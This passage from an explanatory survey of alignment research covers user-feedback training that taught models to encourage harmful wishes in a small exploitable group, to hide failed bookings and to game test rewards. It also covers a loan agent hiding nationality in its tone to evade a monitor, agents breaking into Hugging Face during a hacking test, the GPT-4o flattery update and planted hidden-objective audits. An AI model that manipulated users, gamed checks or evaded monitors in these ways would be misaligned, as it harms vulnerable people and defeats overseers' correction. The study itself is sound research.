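| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as returning to drugs | To encourage the wish |
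| Booking a trip, with a faulty booking tool | No mention of the error | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | A pleasant experience after taking the risk | To leave out the dangers |
| Politics | Agreement | To agree with even the most extreme views |

The starting model rarely did any of this, apart from giving some bad advice on risky choices. Harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. The same happened with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

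In these first runs, every user gave ratings that the model could exploit, which is implausible for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy test with a mixture of users. Those whose backgrounds suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot rewarded encouragement, while those whose backgrounds suggested independence rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to encourage that group's harmful wishes and behaved properly with everyone else. The effect showed little sign of fading as the group shrank, and it occurred even when the users' backgrounds didn't call them gullible.

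The least-change solution explains why exploitable users get so little protection from being rare. Tilting treats each prompt separately, so the best reply to one user doesn't depend on how many others there are. Suppose the starting policy encourages a harmful wish 1% of the time, and an exploitable user gives encouragement one extra point. At β = 0.2, tilting multiplies the odds of encouragement by e⁵, or about 148, which raises the share of encouraging replies to that user to 60%. The distortion on that prompt is 2.1 nats. If 2% of users are like this and nothing changes for the rest, the average distortion is only 0.04 nats.

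This targeting works only if the model can tell the two groups apart. If it couldn't, and each of the other 98% deducted a point for encouragement, encouraging replies would lose 0.96 points on average and become rarer. Hiding information about the rater therefore prevents the targeting, but it also removes the personalisation that makes user ratings attractive to companies. Williams and colleagues note that paid annotators are harder to target for the same reason, unless they write the conversations they rate.

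#### Safety data and vetoes

Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, even when they made up 75% of the data. It did improve the models' scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, but those tests were poor at detecting the harmful behaviour. Models trained with fully exploitable users often scored about the same as the original model, and the scores of the model that targeted 2% of users were indistinguishable from the original's.

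The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and veto harmful ones before training. They tried a general instruction, a written set of principles, a five-point scale of harm, and a version that used the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Vetoes often reduced harm, but none of the four versions was consistently best. In the booking task, the veto stopped the model being trained from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. That model instead learned to ask whether the user really wanted to travel in such weather, which GPT-4o-mini did not veto.

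A veto adds a second evaluator to the reward, and training strengthens whatever behavior satisfies both. In the therapy and politics conversations, the filter removed most of the openly harmful examples, but the model still became harmful by learning from the borderline cases that passed.

When the researchers let a trained therapy model reason in private notes before replying, the notes nearly always justified the harmful reply as good for the user. Such notes may not reflect how the model arrives at its replies, so they aren't enough to establish whether it intends to manipulate anyone.

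The main weakness is that the users were simulated. The experiments show that training exploits such ratings when they exist, but not how many real people rate replies this way. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority is enough, and their 2% result supports this if a deployed model can recognise that minority as easily as theirs did.

### MONA: foresight from the overseer

The booking and advice conversations lasted two turns, so a first reply could influence the rating of the second. Longer tasks give an agent more chances to influence its later evaluation. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a training method to counter this, called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Like the path-specific objectives Sebastian Farquhar had worked on earlier, the method removes an incentive instead of trying to detect its effects.

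Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for its own reward and for every reward that follows. MONA gives it credit only for its own reward plus an approval score, in which an overseer estimates how useful the action will be for the rest of the task:

ordinary credit for step i = rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_T

MONA credit for step i = rᵢ + approvalᵢ

Here r_T is the reward at the last step, and future rewards are not discounted. The agent carries out whole tasks as usual. The developers then split each record into single steps, add the approval to each step's reward, and update the policy as if every step were a complete task. The approval must be based on the overseer's forecast, not on what happened afterwards.

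In one of the test environments, a model turns a request for a program into ten tests and then writes code that has to pass them. Another model scores the tests for validity and correctness but not for how much of the problem they cover. Suppose that thorough tests and trivial ones both earn the full 0.1 points available, and that the model's code then passes 60% of the thorough tests and all the trivial ones. Under ordinary training, the first step earns 0.7 points for thorough tests and 1.1 for trivial ones. At β = 0.1, the difference of 0.4 would multiply the odds of trivial tests over thorough ones by e⁴, or about 55. Under MONA, both earn 0.1, so the least-change solution keeps the starting policy's mixture of tests.

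Farquhar and colleagues prove, assuming a causal diagram of the task, that a MONA agent has an incentive to control the current state, reward and approval, but nothing later. The agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step.

#### Three test environments

In the programming environment, the researchers told the agent, Gemini 1.5 Flash, to program badly to leave room for improvement during training. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was repeating one trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only a list already in order and wrote code that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent earned less measured reward, but its programs did better on thorough tests that neither agent had seen.

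The second environment used invented loan applications. The agent summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. By design, the "correct" decision always followed nationality and matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time. An agent that ignored nationality could therefore average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points per decision, out of a possible 1.

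The ordinary agent beat this ceiling while almost never triggering the monitor. It described the same facts more warmly or more doubtfully depending on nationality, then used that tone when deciding. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the ordinary agent's score dropped sharply. The MONA agent scored close to 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference.

In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, which rewarded mentions of nationality, but the ordinary agent still hid the information in its tone. They think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality. The experiment is therefore good evidence that outcome rewards can teach hidden signals, but weaker evidence that the monitor caused the agent to hide the information.

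The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it sees a box go in. By blocking the camera with one box, the agent can push in both and collect two points instead of one. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, took the final rates from the data that the MONA researchers released for their neural-network agents:

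| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the intended task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |

Training with MONA also stopped an agent that initially blocked the camera every time from doing so. Agents trained to look more than one step ahead blocked the camera more often, and agents trained with noisy approval needed to look further ahead to do the task well.

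#### What it costs and where it fails

Agents trained with MONA earned less measured reward in all three environments, but they lost only reward that the designers didn't want them to have. None of the environments contained a good strategy that the overseer would fail to appreciate, so the experiments don't measure MONA's most important drawback, which is that agents may not learn such strategies. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo, which experts first took for a blunder and which an agent trained with MONA would probably not have learned. They prove that such an agent earns at least as much measured reward as an expert if the approval equals the reward the expert would go on to earn, but ordinary training can usually earn more. They don't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, for which they considered closer monitoring enough.

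A poor choice of approval can also let manipulation return. In the loan task, the researchers tried having a frozen copy of the model make the decision and used the result as approval. The agent learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the copy, and nationality affected decisions again. At the extreme, an overseer who bases approval on the final outcome has recreated ordinary reinforcement learning.

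MONA doesn't address manipulation that earns its reward within a single step, such as a persuasive argument for a wrong answer or a flattering reply to one message. So it would not prevent most of the behaviour in Wen's study, or the manipulation in the therapy and political conversations in Williams's. It might help with the advice conversations, where the first reply earned its reward through what the user did next.

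The researchers built all three environments to contain a multi-step trick. In a fourth environment, where two agents bid in a series of auctions, they expected ordinary training to produce collusion. The agents tried colluding but never settled on it, so MONA had nothing to prevent.

The approval behind the 99.9% figure came from a policy that already solved the task as intended. To test a less ideal overseer, Heath, an independent researcher, replaced that policy with simple classifiers trained on examples to predict intended and unintended behaviour. In the best run, the agent never blocked the camera, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, against about a million in the original study, and most settings had a single run. Heath acknowledges that an agent that usually fails has little opportunity to cheat, so the pilot doesn't show whether a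 learned overseer would stop a competent agent from cheating.

### Records from deployed systems

In controlled experiments, researchers can isolate a cause by changing one part of the training and comparing the results with known answers. Wen's team paid people to judge, but the other studies relied on simulated users or toy worlds. Company records describe real systems and effects, but companies tend to change several things at once and rarely report how far a new model has moved from the old one.

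Experiments and deployment records sometimes show agents doing the same things for a score. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) judged that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's scorer worked.

#### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

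The best-documented case of flattery in a deployed assistant is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* adds that it endorsed harmful and delusional statements. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours.

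OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mixture of reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like a reply. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift because they sometimes favour agreement.

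A small change in weights can have this effect. In an invented example, the main signal subtracts one point for a flattering reply and user ratings add one. With weights of 60% and 40%, flattery loses 0.2 points overall, and with the weights reversed it gains 0.2. If 20% of the starting policy's replies flatter and β = 0.1, tilting gives 3% flattery in the first case and 65% in the second. OpenAI published neither its actual weights nor the distance between the two versions. Its account is an early assessment of its own mistake and doesn't include a test that removed only the new signal.

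Before release, the update generally did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. None of OpenAI's required pre-release tests measured flattery, although its researchers were already studying related problems. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response. That response was weak evidence because it came partly from the same kind of rating that the update had learned to earn. Wen's results also suggest caution about any test that relies on quick approval.

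After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery to its release process and treat behaviour problems, including deception and personality, as grounds for blocking a release. It promised to apply this rule even when user trials looked good and the only evidence against a model was its testers' impressions. It also planned an early trial phase for volunteers and more detailed notes on each update.

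In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should penalise flattery that users come to regret. But the model may have helped to shape the satisfaction measured weeks later, as the recommender system did with Bob in Carroll and colleagues' example.

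## Evidence about goals: reading them from behaviour and internals

After OpenAI's 2025 update, GPT-4o flattered its users more often, as anyone could confirm by reading its replies. It is harder to tell whether the model was trying to please them, because its replies might look the same if training had only strengthened a habit of praise. If a user disliked praise, a model trying to please would stop, but one acting from habit might keep praising them.

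The methods described so far change a policy to fit a given reward, whereas goal inference starts with a policy and looks for a reward or goal that explains it.

| | Fitting | Goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Starts from | A reward and a starting policy | A policy, known from its behaviour or its internals |
| Produces | A new policy | A reward function or a description of a goal |
| Error | The residual, and any distortion beyond the minimum | A goal that wrongly predicts what the agent does |
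| Check | Compliance and divergence on sampled outputs | Behaviour in new situations, or after a change to the internals |

A policy can meet its specification exactly even when nobody knows what goal it has, if any. Correctly describing a misbehaving agent's goal doesn't by itself improve its behaviour.

### Running the tilting formula backwards

The tilting formula turns a starting policy and a reward into a new policy. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, rearranged this formula to calculate the reward from the two policies:

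r(y) = β · ln( new(y) / start(y) ) + β · ln Z

The second term is the same for every reply to a given prompt, so it doesn't affect how the replies rank. The first term is the implicit reward. In the earlier example of four replies, the least-change policy cites a source 80% of the time and β is 0.721. Reply A, which has no source, has an implicit reward of −0.66, and B, C and D each have 0.34. The difference is the one point that the designer gave for a citation.

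Rafailov and colleagues used the rearranged formula to simplify training. They assumed the Bradley–Terry rule, under which people's choices depend only on the difference between two rewards. Subtracting one reward from the other removes Z, which takes too much computation to calculate for a language model, and leaves an expression for people's choices that contains only the new and starting policies. Developers can therefore adjust the policy directly until its implicit rewards match the recorded choices, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues found that the method did at least as well as existing methods on models with up to 6 billion parameters.

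The formula assigns an implicit reward to any policy that can produce the same outputs as the starting policy, and every such policy is optimal for its own implicit reward. The existence of that reward is therefore not evidence of a goal, although the paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", might suggest that the formula uncovers a model's goals. For example, the wasteful policy that gave all the added probability to D has implicit rewards of −0.66 for A, 0 for B and C, and 1.40 for D, and it is exactly the least-change solution for that reward. A policy that came from a bug in the training code would also be the least-change solution for its own implicit reward.

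The implicit reward also depends on the comparison policy. If the comparison policy gives each of the four replies a probability of 25%, the 80% policy has implicit rewards of −0.16 for A, 0.47 for B, −0.03 for C and −0.82 for D. D now ranks below A, although D cites a source and the assistant's behaviour has not changed. Any policy compared with itself has an implicit reward of zero for every reply.

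An implicit reward could still be useful if it could distinguish better outputs from worse ones in new cases. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared implicit rewards with explicit ones, which come from an extra layer on top of the network. They trained both kinds on the same preference comparisons, starting from the same six language models. The implicit rewards were less accurate than the explicit ones on paraphrased or translated replies, but as accurate or more accurate on mathematics and programming, which the training data didn't cover.

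Razin and colleagues attribute the weakness to the formula for implicit reward. Raising a reply's implicit reward means raising the probability of its particular words. For a reply that makes the same point in other words, this may leave the reward unchanged or even lower it. A goal of giving useful answers should not depend so much on wording.

A policy can also assign high implicit rewards to outputs it never produces. Razin and colleagues trained a model with a billion parameters to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Its implicit reward was higher for a correct route than for an incorrect one in 99.3% of test cases, but the model produced no correct routes when asked to write them itself. The implicit reward depends on how much an output's probability has grown, and a probability can grow a great deal and still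 be tiny. If the probability of writing a correct route starts at one in a trillion and becomes 148 times higher, the model still writes one only about once in seven billion attempts.

### Goals and biases

Inverse reinforcement learning, the standard way to infer goals from behaviour, needs an assumption about how well the agent pursues its goal. Researchers often assume that the agent chooses the best action, or that it usually does and its mistakes are random. But people also make systematic mistakes, and trained networks may too. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an investigator could infer without knowing how rational the agent is.

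We can divide an agent into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and includes every bias and limitation of the agent. A pair (R, p) is compatible with a policy if applying p to R produces that policy. Suppose an assistant praises every essay. It might want approval and pursue it competently. It might want to help writers and wrongly judge that praise helps them. Or it might want to criticise and always do the opposite of what it wants. Observing its responses to more essays can't distinguish these explanations, since all three predict praise every time.

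Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. Their theorem assumes the agent's full policy is known, so even unlimited observation of its behaviour would not by itself identify its reward function. Whatever someone does on the agent's behalf, some reward function compatible with that policy makes the loss at least half the worst possible.

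#### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Scientists usually choose between theories that fit the same data by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and they describe three pairs that are simple but useless:

- The planner ignores the reward function and always follows the observed policy, and the reward is zero everywhere.
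- The planner takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the agent actually does and 0 for anything else.
- The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward function is the negative of the previous one.

In a talk, Armstrong described the second kind of explanation as the theory that humans are fully rational and that every decision they make is the best they could have made.

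These pairs are close to the simplest possible. Suppose the shortest program for the policy takes a million bits, and each operation, such as applying a planner to a reward function, adds at most 100 more. One such operation turns any compatible pair into the policy, so no compatible pair can be shorter than 999,900 bits. The useless pairs add only a few operations to the policy, so they are at most a few hundred bits longer.

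Simplicity also can't distinguish a goal from its opposite. If a planner p and a reward function R explain the policy, so do −R and a planner that negates its reward function and then runs p. The two negations cancel, and describing them takes very few extra bits.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would consider reasonable is more complex than the useless ones. One reason they give is that a full account of human bias must be very detailed. For example, it would have to explain why, in one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for chocolate more than how much they would pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and sometimes change their minds when someone argues with them.

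The conjecture is open to a fair objection. If a person's behaviour really comes from goals and biases, the shortest program for that behaviour might describe those goals and biases and derive the behaviour from them. The reasonable explanation would then be about as simple as the useless ones. The simplicity rule would no longer favour a wrong explanation, but it still couldn't pick out the reasonable one, which would be tied with the useless explanations and the reversed one.

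Another objection is that the argument proves too much, since a physicist could also reverse a law of nature and then reverse its effects. The physicist can ignore this because both versions predict the same observations, and predictions are what physics needs. Someone who only wants to predict an agent whose whole policy is known can likewise use any compatible pair. The choice of pair matters to someone who wants to satisfy the agent's preferences, or who has seen the policy only in some situations and must guess the rest.

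Armstrong and Mindermann answer that the investigator has to add assumptions about what counts as a goal and what counts as a mistake. They call these normative assumptions, and argue that people must share many of them, because people often agree about what others want. The same assumptions may not apply to a language model. But the theorem applies to an investigator who has only the policy, whereas the developers of an artificial agent also know how they trained it and can examine its network.

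### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

An investigator with a candidate goal can ask how much that goal helps predict the agent's behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that this predictive value justifies attributing goals to anything. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns his idea into a numerical measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

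For a given utility function U, which plays the same role as a reward function, they consider every level of success that an agent could have. For each level, they take the most random policy that achieves it. When the agent makes a single decision, this policy has the form

model(a) = e^(b·U(a)) / Z

where b is higher for more successful agents. This is a tilt of the policy that chooses at random among all actions, with b in place of 1/β. The score compares the best of these models with random guessing:

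MEG = the highest average of ln( model(a) / random(a) ) for any b

The average is over the actions the agent actually takes. In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves one way or the other. Suppose it moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best model gives that move a probability of 0.8, so the average logarithm of its predictions is 0.8 · ln 0.8 + 0.2 · ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

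The mouse's score is 0.193 nats, the same as the distortion needed to raise the share of replies with a source from 50% to 80%. The best model has the same average utility as the agent, so by the Pythagorean identity MEG equals the model's KL divergence from random behaviour. This is the smallest distortion that would make a random agent as successful as the observed one, so MEG measures how unlikely the agent's success would be by accident.

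A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because the mouse's failure is as unlikely to be an accident as success would be, and they note that an investigator could add a minus sign for agents that do worse than chance. The sign would distinguish seeking cheese from avoiding it, but only by assuming that the mouse is avoiding the cheese rather than trying to get it and systematically failing. Armstrong and Mindermann say that normative assumptions like this one cannot come from observation.

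#### When the true goal is known

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a small grid where an agent had to reach a goal square without falling off a cliff. The agent's score fell towards zero as they made its moves more random, which is how the measure should behave.

In a second test, they enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four in each direction and calculated the best policy each time. The agent's score for its true reward fell, because a larger goal is easier to reach by accident. They then had a neural network search for the utility function that best predicted the agent, and the score for that function stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its moves better than the true one did. An investigator who picked the highest-scoring function would have concluded that the agent cared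 about a few particular squares, and would have mispredicted what it would do if those squares were blocked.

A high score also can't show whether an agent values something for itself or as a means to something else. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's actions affect an outcome only through some intermediate variable, the agent scores at least as high for the intermediate variable as for the outcome. For example, an assistant whose replies affect its reward only through a rater's approval would score at least as high for approval as for reward.

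The choice of variables matters even more for language models. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for the goal of taking exactly the actions it takes, so MacDermott and colleagues say there is little point in scoring a language model on the text it writes. If the investigator leaves out the variable the agent's goal depends on, the score can be misleadingly low. The calculation also requires running different policies in the agent's environment, and experiments so far have used only tiny environments.

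Finally, a MEG score applies only to the situations in which it was measured. Two almost identical policies can score very differently if one early difference leads them into different situations. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that studying how an agent responds to deliberate changes might separate its real goals from ones that only happen to fit its behaviour.

### Whether the reward becomes the goal

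In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that developers shouldn't conclude that an agent's goal is the reward they used to train it. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. He doesn't expect training to produce such agents by default.

His argument starts from the effect of reward in training, which is to change the network after an action so that similar actions become more likely in similar situations. In his example, a person presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is processing information about rubbish and bins at the time, so each press strengthens whatever computations led the robot to pick things up. The robot may later learn what the button does, but no past reward has strengthened a tendency to press it, so the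 robot has no particular reason to start. A robot that by then cares about tidying might avoid the button, since pressing it could change what the robot cares about.

Turner argues that training selects for anything that always accompanies reward as strongly as it selects for reward itself, so the fact that it selects agents that get a lot of reward doesn't show that they aim for it. If an agent is rewarded exactly when it reaches a goal square, and the goal is the only red object, then aiming for reward, for the goal or for red objects works equally well. He adds that evolution selected animals for passing on their genes, yet people mostly pursue other things. Proofs that reinforcement learning finds the policy with the most reward don't settle whether real agents aim for reward, because they require the agent to try everything, and a real agent that did so would soon destroy itself.

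In a 2023 note, Turner limited the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy from its rewards without learning a model of the world to plan with. PPO, a common method for training language models, is one of them. He also expects capable agents to value reward somewhat, as many people value pleasure, though not as their main aim.

#### The replies

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, commented on the essay that an agent with a sophisticated understanding of the world would usually get more reward by choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded than by trying to do the task. Training should therefore come to favour choosing actions for their expected reward. He thought incomplete exploration would protect the task goal only if the reward matched the task perfectly in practice.

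Lukas Finnveden points out that an assistant trained on human feedback can almost always do slightly better by working out which answer the rater will like most. This happened in the experiments on manipulation, where a flattering reply or a convincing wrong answer earned more reward than honest work, so training favoured attention to the rater instead of the task.

Steve Byrnes thought Turner's claim should be that agents won't *necessarily* try to maximise reward. He answered that a small advantage may not be enough. Early in training, reward and task usually go together, so an agent could come to want to do the task, get the reward or both. An agent that wants to do the task and understands its situation might then avoid experiences that would change it. Other features of training, such as penalties on large weights, could also favour a policy that earns slightly less.

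Chris van Merwijk, a co-author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, questioned how new the argument was. That paper had already distinguished the objective used in training from any objective a trained network pursues. Turner answered that the paper still called the reward an objective, which he considers misleading. Much of this exchange is about terminology, but Christiano and Turner also disagree about what training would produce.

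The experiments on fitting can't distinguish between the two views, because they measured what the policies did in the kind of situation that earned the reward. The models that learned to encourage harmful wishes in gullible users might have been predicting the rating, or they might equally have learned a habit triggered by certain phrases in a user's background. Tilting predicts the same change in behaviour in either case. METR's finding that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to understand a scorer fits Christiano's view better, since those agents evidently paid attention to how they would be judged. But it doesn't show that they would choose a high score over a completed task.

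Turner also said that he had not analysed agents that begin as language models. These models are trained on text about rewards, graders and tests before they receive their first reward. The robot in his example had no thoughts about the button for the reward to strengthen, but a language model may well produce thoughts about its grader from the start.

### Looking for a goal inside the network

If behaviour and training history leave several goals possible, an investigator can examine the network's internals. In 2022 the researcher John Wentworth proposed a method called "retargeting the search". It assumes that a capable network contains a general search process, which takes a target and looks for ways to reach it, and that the network's concepts roughly match human ones. The investigator would find where the network stores the target, work out how the network represents the wanted goal,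 and replace the target with that representation. This would avoid relying on training with a reward to produce the right goal, although someone would still have to choose the goal.

The proposal fails if the network has no separate target to replace, which is plausible. A chess program, for example, searches through possible moves, but much of its strength comes from rules for judging which positions are likely to win. If the search were instead directed to keep as many pawns as possible, those rules would be nearly useless and the program would need new ones. Training a network for one kind of task favours such shortcuts throughout the network. The search may also involve many smaller targets that serve an outermost one, and only the outermost would be worth replacing.

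#### Probes and transplanted weights

*Searching for Goals* reports an attempt to do this with a small agent in Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft. The agent had to survive, fight monsters, gather materials and make tools, and it earned rewards for a series of achievements. Its network had about 5 million parameters and trained for a billion steps.

The researchers first looked for goals in the network's activity by training linear probes, which take a weighted sum of the activity, to predict what the agent was trying to do. The probes were accurate, but so were probes that saw only the contents of the game screen, because the surroundings often make it clear what a player should do next. The accuracy was therefore no evidence that the network represented a goal. When the researchers pushed the network's activity in the directions the probes had found, the agent didn't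 pursue different goals.

This kind of control matters for any claim to have read a goal from a network, because without the second set of probes, the first would have looked like a success. The negative result is also limited, since a linear probe would miss a goal that the network stored in a more complicated form, or one the researchers hadn't thought to look for.

They then tried editing the network's weights. They trained copies of the agent for another 50 million steps on new rewards, such as a reward only for killing cows, with a strong penalty on changing the weights. They then copied the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Copying between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough to make the original agent do as well on the new task as the fully retrained one.

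The transplant was a much better way to redirect the agent, but it is weak evidence that the researchers had found the agent's goal. They trained a policy on the new reward and then copied some of the resulting weights. They didn't read the old goal or write a new one by hand. The penalty had also favoured changes in few places during training.

*Searching for Goals* calls its own evidence inconclusive. The transplanted weights might evaluate how well actions serve a goal, or might only strengthen immediate reactions, such as attacking a nearby cow. The researchers found no sign of long-term planning that they could redirect. Each goal also seemed to have its own set of weights, and there was no common place where any goal could be written.

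*Searching for Goals* describes work by Mini and colleagues (2023) on a maze-solving network with a feature that only partly matched the true goal. Changing that feature changed where the agent went. The paper also describes an agent that plans by searching in two directions, but there was no practical way to give it another target in its environment. So some trained networks contain something like a target or a search, but no general method yet finds both and lets an investigator set the target for the search.

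#### Audits with a planted objective

The Craftax researchers didn't know in advance what goal the agent had, so when a probe failed, they couldn't tell whether the probe was poor or there was nothing to find. Researchers at Anthropic avoided this problem in 2025 by deliberately giving a language model a hidden objective. They taught it about errors in the reward models used to train assistants, then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model then exploited other errors that it had never been rewarded for exploiting. This is better evidence of an objective than the trained behaviour alone, because a set of separate habits would not have extended to the new cases.

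Four teams that didn't know the objective then investigated the model, and three of them found it. Their methods included searching the training data, testing the model with unusual prompts, and using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into features that people can often interpret. The fourth team, which could question the model but had no access to its weights or training data, did not find the objective.

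The experiment shows that a combination of methods can uncover a real hidden objective, and that access matters a lot. But the training data contained documents about the errors that the model exploited, and an objective that arises by accident may not leave evidence that is so easy to search for. The teams also knew to look for a hidden objective. A probe failed in Wen's study after a similar one had succeeded on deliberately trained errors, which is another reason to be cautious about results from planted cases.

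### Predicting what an agent does next

Suppose a designer has fitted an assistant to the citation rule. It cites a source in 80% of its replies, with zero residual and the minimum distortion of 0.193 nats. The assistant might be supporting its claims with real sources, or it might be adding text that looks like a source. If every test question has a well-known source, both behaviours produce the same replies and measurements.

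When no source exists, an assistant that supports its claims would leave the citation out, while one that adds source-like text would invent a reference. The designer can test for this difference without reading the network or settling what a goal is. Passing the test wouldn't show that the assistant cares about accuracy, because it might cite real sources only when the user seems likely to check. Another test could examine that possibility, but some other explanation would always fit the behaviour seen so far.

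An investigator who starts from the assistant's replies has the same difficulty. A utility function that rewards real sources and one that rewards source-like text would predict ordinary replies equally well, and both would get the same MEG score. Examining the network could help if one part checked whether a source exists and disabling that part made the assistant start inventing references. That would be evidence about how the assistant produces citations, but it would apply to other kinds of question only if the network used the same part for those too.
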